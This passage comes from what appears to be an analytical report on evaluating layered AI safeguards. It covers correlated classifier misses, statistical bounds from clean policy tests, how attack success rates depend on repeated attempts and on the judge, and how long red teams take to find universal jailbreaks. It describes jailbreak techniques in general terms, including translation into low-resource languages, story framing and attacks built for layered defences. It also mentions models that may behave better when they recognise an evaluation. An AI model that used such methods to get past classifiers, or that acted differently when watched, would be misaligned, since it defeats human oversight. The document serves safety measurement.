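p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests that each layer misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and both layers miss a share p₁p₂ of requests. ρ is positive if the layers tend to miss the same requests and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each layer's result varies from request to request. Multiplying ρ by it converts the correlation into a share of requests.

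If two layers each miss 5% of requests, the square root is √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 4.75%. When the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, both layers miss 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75%, or about 2.6% of requests. This is about ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

| ρ | Requests that both layers miss |
|---|---|
| −0.053 (lowest possible here) | 0% |
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
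| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the number of requests that both layers miss, compared with independent layers. Two layers that never miss the same request would let nothing through, so independence isn't the best possible case.

### The overlap in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's counts for its image generator are detailed enough to calculate ρ for the prompt layer and the image layer.

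| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Image layer missed | 87 | 107 |
| Prompt layer missed | 156 | 242 |
| Both missed: predicted by independence | about 20 | about 56 |
| Both missed: actual | 27 | 58 |
| Both missed: if the misses overlapped as much as possible | 87 | 107 |
| ρ | about 0.08 | about 0.02 |

If the two classifiers failed independently, we would expect about 20 joint misses in standard mode (87 × 156 / 685). The actual number was seven higher, which is on the borderline of what chance could produce. In thinking mode it was two higher than expected, which is well within the range of chance. So the two classifiers failed almost independently on these prompts, perhaps because one checks the wording of a request and the other checks the finished picture.

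The table includes only images that the model drew, so it can't show whether the classifiers tend to fail on the same requests as the model's own training does. The drop in both layers' recall in thinking mode (see the previous section) suggests that they do.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Long before language models, software engineers tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. If they did, two versions that each failed once in 1,000 uses would fail together only once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, the versions' failures were strongly correlated.

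One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Littlewood and Strigini give an equation for two systems, A and B, that detect intruders on a computer network:

P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Each attack x has a probability θ_A(x) of getting past A and θ_B(x) of getting past B. Q_A and Q_B are the averages of these probabilities over the attacks that arrive. The last term is their covariance, which is positive if attacks that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B. The joint failure rate can be far above Q_A Q_B even though the equation assumes that the detectors fail independently on any given attack.

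Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are undisguised, and neither of two layers ever misses one. The other 10% are well disguised, and each layer misses half of them, independently of the other layer. Each layer then misses 5% of all harmful requests, and both miss a quarter of the disguised ones, which is 2.5% of all harmful requests. That is about the same as with ρ = 0.5, even though the layers miss disguised requests independently.

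An adaptive attacker makes this much worse by noticing that the disguise often works and sending only disguised requests, 25% of which get past both layers. That is a hundred times the 0.25% that a developer would have calculated by multiplying. Neither layer has become worse, and ρ is zero within the attacker's requests.

The low correlations in the Images 2.0 data therefore depend as much on OpenAI's fixed prompts as on its classifiers. An attacker would search for prompts that pass both layers, and could then reuse and vary whatever produced the 27 images both classifiers missed. Against an open-source system with classifiers on its inputs and outputs, a standard attack succeeded 0% of the time, while an attack designed for layered systems succeeded 71% of the time.

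### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make redundant systems fail together less often. *Separation* isolates the systems from shared causes of failure, such as by giving them separate power supplies or separate teams of programmers. At best, this makes their failures independent, but it rarely does so because the systems still receive the same inputs. *Forced diversity* makes the systems work differently, such as by requiring different algorithms. *Tailored diversity* uses knowledge of each system's weaknesses to make each system strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. In principle, forced and tailored diversity can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the systems failed independently.

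Separation helps more against some threats than others. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Internet's 13 root name servers. If each had its own well-chosen password, an attacker would need about 13 times the effort to break into all of them, but a flaw in software they all ran would remove most of that extra effort. Permission checks can also share a weakness. In X's office tasks, the relabelling that got past the first guard would also have got past a second guard that read the file's current label.

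*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared different kinds of check on the same 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a language-model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
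| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The correlation between the two judges works out at about 0.43. Both were built on models from the same company, but a judge built on a DeepSeek model correlated about as strongly with the other judges. Buying classifiers from two suppliers may therefore be closer to separation than to real diversity.

The fixed patterns failed differently from the judges, but they sometimes missed a lot. They missed 46 of the 87 actions that needed blocking in a set they hadn't been written for, which mostly involved cloud services and similar infrastructure. Even if two layers fail independently, a layer that misses half of such actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses. Adding patterns for cloud services lowered the pattern check's overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but the new patterns caught nothing that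 a group of three judges would have let through. A developer who measured only the pattern check would have reported an improvement that the whole system didn't get.

Yang detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but this does not show that they are independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the patterns and judges overlapped noticeably. None of the tests included an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

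Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, because the two best detectors on average needn't make the best pair. Suppose half of all harmful requests involve violence and half involve fraud. Layer A misses 2% of the violence requests and 20% of the fraud requests, and layer B does the reverse. Each misses 11% overall. At most 2% of the requests in either category are missed by both layers, so the pair misses at most 2% of the total, however correlated their failures are.

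OpenAI's published figures don't allow this calculation. The Images 2.0 card gives results for each layer but not for each category of harm. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) gives results for each category but combines all the blocks into one figure, so outsiders can't calculate joint misses for that product at all.

### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Testing against an adaptive attacker is also difficult because the attacker writes different prompts for different layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that "failing together" can then mean three things.

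| Measurement | What stays fixed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful task | Whether an attacker can get the same task past each layer, with a new prompt for each |
| Joint failure | The prompt | Whether both layers miss the same prompt |
| Residual | Nothing | How often attacks on the whole assembled system succeed |

An attacker who wants the fake message from a bank might get the request past a filter for odd-looking text by writing it in smooth prose, and past a classifier based on meaning by writing it in an unusual code. Both layers are vulnerable on this task, but each would catch the prompt that defeated the other, so they don't fail together on either prompt.

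The formula at the start of this section describes joint failure, but it doesn't give the residual under attack. An attacker may find a new prompt that gets past every layer at once, or may fail to find one even though each layer is easy to beat alone. Layers can also affect each other, because a layer that changes the prompt or the model's instructions changes the text that the model and any later layers receive.

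Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on a system with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. They gave an attack program 100 harmful tasks and information about the defence it faced. The program combined sentences from a fixed pool into prompts, kept the most promising ones and repeated this for 30 generations. A second attack used a language model that read the target's reply and rewrote its prompt. It tried about 24 prompts per task, while the first tried 720. Both attacks ran three times.

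| Safeguard | How it works | Success of recombining attack | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's activations | 73% | 21% | 26% |
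| Early-layer probe | Reads activations at an earlier stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Instructs the model in a way that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Classifier | Judges prompts and responses, using a separate model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

### The baseline for shared vulnerability

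The six safeguards other than the classifier seemed to share many weaknesses under the recombining attack. For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the lists of tasks on which the attack succeeded, and got values from 0.488 to 0.646.

They then ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard. The lists from separate runs had an average correlation of 0.620, about the same as the lists from attacks on two different safeguards. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between runs.

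It was easier to get the model to do some tasks than others, as in Littlewood and Strigini's equation, and this variation accounted for 71% or 83% of the correlation, depending on the method. The safeguards were far from independent, but the experiment provides no evidence that similarities in how they work were the cause. Without the baseline, a reader would probably have concluded that two probes reading the same model share a blind spot.

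Measuring joint failure also required a control. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts, the failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither safeguard blocked any prompts. This became obvious only when the researchers also ran the undefended model on those prompts.

### Estimated and measured residuals

Developers would like to calculate the residual from tests of the separate layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried this by counting the tasks on which every layer had failed when attacked alone. They then attacked the assembled system for comparison.

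With the classifier included, only about 2% of attacks succeeded, which was too few for the comparison to be informative. They therefore removed it and tested the six remaining safeguards together, as well as four pairs of them. The estimated attack success rate was too low in all five comparisons. For the six safeguards together, the estimate was 47% and the actual rate was 57%. For the pairs, the estimates were 7 to 9 percentage points too low.

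Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but for the pairs, randomness in the attack could explain most of it. Two runs of the attack against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of tasks. With a correlation of 0.620 between the runs, the formula implies that both succeed on only 67%. Someone who treated the runs as tests of two separate layers would therefore predict a 67% success rate when the true rate is 74%, even though there are no layers to interact. Under either explanation, results from separate attacks on each layer can't be combined to give an estimate for the whole system.

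Multiplying the six success rates would have been much worse, since it gives 14%. Each rate already reflects the requests the model itself declined, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times.

Interaction between the layers is a better explanation for the false refusals, because no attack was involved and the results were identical in all three repeats. The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, and it refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they seem to make it refuse requests that it would answer with either one alone.

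The classifier alone let through 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts. All seven safeguards together let through 2% and refused 83%. Adding the other six therefore gave almost no measurable extra protection against this attack and more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts.

### A different attack and a different model

The classifier's 3% came from the recombining attack, which surrounds a request with sentences that a classifier can recognise as a jailbreak attempt. The rewriting attack rephrased the request itself until the request looked harmless. It tried only a thirtieth as many prompts, but 19% of its attempts succeeded.

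Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of these attempts still failed against the classifier. But 78% also failed against the undefended model, so the classifier may have added very little, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate searches. The refusal-priming prompt did nothing against the recombining attack but let through only 7% of the rewriting attack. A developer who had tested only the recombining attack might well have removed the layer that worked best against the rewriting attack.

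The results also changed with the model. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily, the recombining attack succeeded on only about 15% of tasks without safeguards. The baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 across pairs of runs, too widely to be useful for comparison. The estimate for the six safeguards was again too low (1.3%, against a measured 6.3%). The full system let through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless prompt.

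Both models are small and date from 2023, and every attack consisted of a single message, so the results can't be used to predict the failure rates of a current commercial system, or of an agent that reads malicious instructions in a document. The experiment shows which calculations can go wrong, and how large the errors were in one case. Alotaibi and Ahmed deliberately chose a weakly protected model because the correlation between two layers' failures can't be measured if the layers hardly ever fail. Anyone who tries to repeat the work on a strong system will face this problem.

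### What a correlated layer is still worth

Correlation reduces the benefit of an extra layer but rarely removes it. With ρ = 0.5, adding a second layer that also misses 5% still cuts the misses from 5% to 2.6%. Yang's two judges together missed about half as many actions as either did alone. In the software experiments, the combined versions were much more reliable on average than single ones, despite their correlated failures. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) makes the same point about average reliability.

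If the layers don't interfere with each other, the second layer's incremental detection is p₁ × (1 − q), where q is the share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 also misses. At ρ = 0.5 in the example, q is 52.5%. This is far worse than the 5% it would be if the layers failed independently, but layer 2 still catches nearly half of layer 1's misses.

A second layer may still not be worth adding. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as assembled systems, and none did better than its stronger member alone. In those cases the weaker safeguard added false refusals or computing time without improving protection. The fair comparison is between the pair and a single layer set to block as many harmless requests as the pair does. Karne's best pair of monitors only narrowly beat such a layer.

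## What policy tests and red-team exercises can establish

Testing each layer separately doesn't reliably predict how much harm gets through the whole system, so developers also have to test the layers together. For this they mostly use policy tests and red-team exercises, which support different claims even when both produce a percentage.

### What a clean policy test rules out

Suppose the e-mail assistant answers all 520 prompts of a policy test without a violation. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^520. This chance falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

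p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%

An assistant that fails on more than 0.57% of prompts would pass the whole test less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.57% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When an assistant passes all n prompts in a test, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*.

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is compatible with up to about 5,700 failures per million similar requests. With 2,100 prompts, the limit is about 1,400 per million. To lower the limit by a factor of ten, the developer needs ten times as many prompts.

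The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. A system could pass and still fail every time on a kind of request that users often send but the test hardly contains (Kaur 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). Kaur compared two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries, which shows that the test sets don't represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

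### Near-duplicate prompts and repeated answers

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request, because their makers fill in templates or paraphrase. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests in ten wordings each. If the assistant always treats the ten wordings alike, the test contains only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound is 5.6%, about ten times what it would be with 520 independent trials.

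Results for different wordings usually agree only partly. Statisticians then divide the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is now the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones. With 25 wordings and the same correlation, they count as about 153. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for an exact bound, but positive correlation always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

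Sampling several responses per prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, although Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% (4 of 1,640) to 1.2% (20 of 1,640). The card doesn't report this share, which is the one that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

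### How far a clean result should change a belief

Developers often want to know whether a system's failure rate is acceptable or too high. Kaur compares a higher rate p with a lower rate rp and divides the chance of a clean result under the higher rate by the chance under the lower one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A ratio near 1 means that the result hardly distinguishes the two rates. Kaur sets r at 0.5, since safety reports most commonly claim to have halved a failure rate. (The earlier calculation about enforcement used the same method with a lower rate of zero.)

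A clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a rate of 0.1% against a rate of 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally probable should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to 7%.

The number of prompts a developer needs depends on the rate to be ruled out and on how strong the evidence has to be.

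| What a clean result should achieve | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a system with the higher rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The 299 is again close to the rule of three, which gives 300 (3 divided by 1%). AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first three standards at a rate of 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%.

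The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the two cases seem equally likely before testing. Release makes sense only once the odds that the system is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1%.

Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. If 100,000 prompts is the practical maximum, a clean result can't halve the odds of any failure rate below about 14 in a million. Reanalysing the same results can't raise the ceiling. A stricter judge may help, because it counts more answers as failures and so makes the event under test more common. Kaur doesn't claim to know which harms are too rare for such testing. For any that are, a developer needs another kind of evidence,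 because no set of prompts within the budget would be large enough.

Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one takes far more prompts than bounding the failure rate of either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. AdvBench can provide good evidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but it gives only a 23% chance of detecting that fall.

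### One failure compared with none

Kaur also calculates how much evidence a single failure provides, and finds that a clean result provides more when the harm is common. The direction of the evidence matters as well as its strength. The table shows the factor by which each result changes the odds when n is 520 and the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Higher rate | No failures | One failure |
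|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% | 1.7 towards the lower rate | 1.2 towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.9 towards the higher rate |

At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, and at 0.5% about two or three. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, so it is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur writes that a clean result "outweighs" a failure in this range, which is misleading because both results support the lower rate, though the clean result supports it more strongly.

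A clean result is stronger evidence for the lower rate than a failure is for the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below 0.13%, the failure is stronger evidence. For very rare harms, a clean result changes the odds almost not at all, because it is likely under both rates. One failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, and would raise them more if the two rates were further apart.

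A harmful answer that testers have reproduced and checked also shows that the system can produce the harm, however rarely it does so. No number of clean answers could rule that out. If a developer claims that a permission check enforces a ban, one prohibited action within the check's scope refutes the claim, however many clean runs came before.

### Attacks that can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one

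The same reasoning applies to red-team exercises that fail to break a system. Let q₁ be the chance that the exercise finds harm if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptably safe. When the exercise finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an exercise breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack raises the odds that the system is safe ninefold. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to change the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1%. If an exercise breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, a failed attack raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first exercise. If an exercise breaks 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, a failed attack provides no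 evidence, because it was equally likely against either. The same is true of a weak attack that fails against nearly everything.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment provides measured success rates for a similar comparison. Their recombining attack succeeded on 74% of tasks when the model had no safeguard, on 72% with the likelihood filter and on 3% with the classifier. The attack therefore failed on 26%, 28% and 97% of tasks respectively. Compared with having no safeguard, a failure on one task barely raises the odds that the filter is on, but raises the odds that the classifier is on by a factor of 3.7.

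To show that an attack is a good test, evaluators therefore need its success rate against strong systems as well as weak ones. They can estimate q₁ by attacking a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the attack's success rate against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone accepts is safe. If the model under test can recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, using the reference model's rate overstates how strongly a failed attack suggests that the model is safe.

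Evaluators can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one independent trial. A second would need a new attacker who doesn't know what the first one learned. By this standard, the 198,000 queries in Anthropic's test of its two-stage classifiers amount to far fewer trials.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Many red-team exercises succeed some of the time, and readers want to compare their success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates from two exercises can be compared only if they accurately estimate quantities that are worth comparing. In practice, both exercises must pursue the same harmful goals under the same conditions, combine repeated attempts in the same way, and use a judge that is about equally accurate on both sets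 of answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one drug and two-year survival for another, which would be an unfair comparison at any sample size.

Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to each request, succeeded on 31% of requests. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged but varies the settings that control how randomly the model writes, succeeded on 89%, and Huang and colleagues concluded that it was more effective. But the study generated only one response per request for GCG, compared with 392 for Generation Exploitation (eight at each of 49 settings), and scored only the one of those 392 that looked most harmful.

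The choice of test requests can also make a success rate meaningless. In another study, jailbreaks succeeded over 80% of the time on requests about political activities that OpenAI's policy supposedly prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests and found that answering them would clearly break the policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly wouldn't in two. A list of "adult content" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model could fail a policy test built from such prompts by answering requests that the policy allows.

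### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. An attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, so it can rise from 1% to 98% just because the attacker made more attempts, even if the system and the attack stay the same.

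A single-attempt success rate isn't enough to predict the success rate over many attempts. Suppose one system gives a harmful answer 1% of the time to every request, while another always gives a harmful answer to one request in a hundred and never to the others. Both fail 1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has obtained harmful answers to 63% of requests from the first system and 1% from the second. The earlier conversion of a 50% success rate over ten prompt injections into 7% per attempt therefore assumed that all targets are equally vulnerable.

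Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they made Llama 2's output more random. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because many requests that had almost no chance of getting a harmful answer now had a small one.

Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, each method got about 50 attempts per request, while the plain requests got only one. Against Llama 2 7B, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests and the plain requests on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with settings that made the model's outputs very random, and succeeded on 83%. Their judge was not identical to the original, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's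 apparent advantage probably came from its extra attempts.

Repeated requests can draw harmful answers from a model even without very random settings. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B at the default setting of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a harmful answer. With 100 responses per request, the most demanding judge found at least one harmful answer for half the requests, and a researcher's informal reading put the share at 42%. A policy test with one response per prompt would have given this model a perfect score, yet a user who kept asking would often have got a harmful answer. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the rates may not carry over to current products, but any system whose answers sometimes vary needs to be tested with many responses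 per prompt.

The number of responses each attack is allowed can change which one looks more effective. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that hides it in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, and the story attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the story attack's rose to 66%. The change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

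### The same judge can favour one system

Nguyen and colleagues also scored attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successes, while a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. In most of the Vicuna responses that the researchers read, the model had translated the request back into English without refusing it or helping with it.

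Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the judge has recall R and false-positive rate F, a system with a true attack success rate α will on average appear to have a rate of

R × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both give harmful answers 50% of the time. A judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second system's. Different writing styles could cause such a difference. Claude 2.1, for instance, had a way of responding safely that two judges in a published study often mistook for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

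### Measuring effort

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeed within a fixed budget. Evaluators can also define what counts as success and measure how much work it takes to achieve it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra is much better than Sol at resisting the kinds of jailbreak in that set, but it doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a working jailbreak outside it.

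The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures how long experts take to break a system's safeguards. The institute's red team looks for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as an unprotected model's. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for another system released six months later. The team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so counting the systems broken would not have shown this progress.

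In *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's leader, Davies (2025), calls the time needed to break a model "a pretty rough metric". The time varies greatly with the type of harm. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. It also varies between developers, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours for recent models. A developer who quoted only the biological figure would give a false impression of how well the product resists other misuse.

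The institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the red team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for what seems to be the same test. This figure doesn't show a decline from the earlier seven hours, because that test used biology requests rather than hacking requests. By late October 2026, UK AISI had not listed a second edition of its trends report among its posts, so the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours seems to be its latest published comparison of that kind.

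Each of these times is a single observation, and how soon an attacker succeeds depends partly on luck. If an attacker is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, the second of two equally strong systems would take at least 42 times as long to break as the first in about 2% of comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours. But the second would take at least 1.4 times as long in 42% of comparisons, so a difference between 5 hours and 7 isn't good evidence that the second system is stronger.

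The time also depends on what the attacker already knows. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, whereas the 7-hour attack required a new one. If somebody published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes. Automation also reduces the hours an expert needs to spend. In February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

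The time needed, like a pass rate for a whole product, reflects the combined effect of all the active layers. The institute notes that the improvement followed new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but the 40-fold difference doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Why the two results can't be averaged

If h(x) is the chance that the system fails on prompt x, a policy test estimates the mean of h(x) over the kind of prompts its makers chose, while a red team searches for the prompts where h(x) is highest. Adding more prompts of the same kind to a policy test makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Giving a red team more time can raise the highest h(x) it finds but can't lower it.

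Suppose the e-mail assistant passes 998 of 1,000 policy prompts. After six hours, a red-teamer finds a wording that gets the assistant to write the fraudulent bank message nine times out of ten, so it resists that wording 10% of the time. The average of 99.8% and 10% is about 55%, which measures neither the share of ordinary requests the assistant handles safely nor the chance of stopping a fraudster who knows the wording. If the red-teamer had found nothing and given up after five hours, someone might have averaged 99.8% with 100% and reported 99.9% for the same assistant.

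Tests of commercial models show that an average can hide a lot. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 models without the filters that a finished product would have. It used both fixed single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. The study was done for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

| Model | Attack success, fixed prompts | Attack success, adaptive conversations |
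|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on fixed prompts, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Against Amazon's three Nova models, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than fixed prompts, by about 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. An adaptive attacker could have started with the fixed prompt and should therefore do at least as well, so the two tests probably also differed in their goals or attacks, and adaptation alone can't explain the gap between their results.

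The one legitimate way to combine such figures is to estimate the total harm. A developer could multiply the failure rate for ordinary users by their number, do the same for attackers, and weight each failure by the damage it causes. But this requires knowing how many users are attackers, how long they keep trying and whether they share what works. Neither test measures any of these, and anyone who takes a simple average is making unstated assumptions about all of them.

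## What developers and official bodies report today

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards. A card can contain dozens of policy tests and red-team results, and the layers of defence active during testing can differ from one table to the next.

### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI ran its main policy tests and jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra on the model alone. The September 2026 card also has results with safeguards on, some from outside testers.

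| Test | Layers active for Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks refused | Model alone | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | Model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests answered | Model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful biology requests refused (SecureBio) | Model and safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | Model and safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |
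| Prompt injection succeeds within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | Model and safeguards | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The 99.8% for the model alone and the 82.9% for the safeguarded system come from different sets of requests and different ways of grading the answers, so the lower figure doesn't show that the safeguards make Astra worse. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose the requests used to test the safeguarded system. To find out what the safeguards add, someone would have to run those requests again with the safeguards off.

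OpenAI also reports false refusals. In biology, Astra refused more harmless requests than Sol. The rate rose from 1.1% to 2.2% for the model alone, which OpenAI calls a slight regression, and from 1% to 4.7% in SecureBio's test. OpenAI's summary, however, claims that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

The jailbreak comparison probably exaggerates Astra's advantage over Sol, because almost any newer model will look much stronger on prompts aimed at older ones. OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected Sol to do badly. On one set of biology prompts, Sol refused only 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the improvement isn't just familiarity with one attacker's style.

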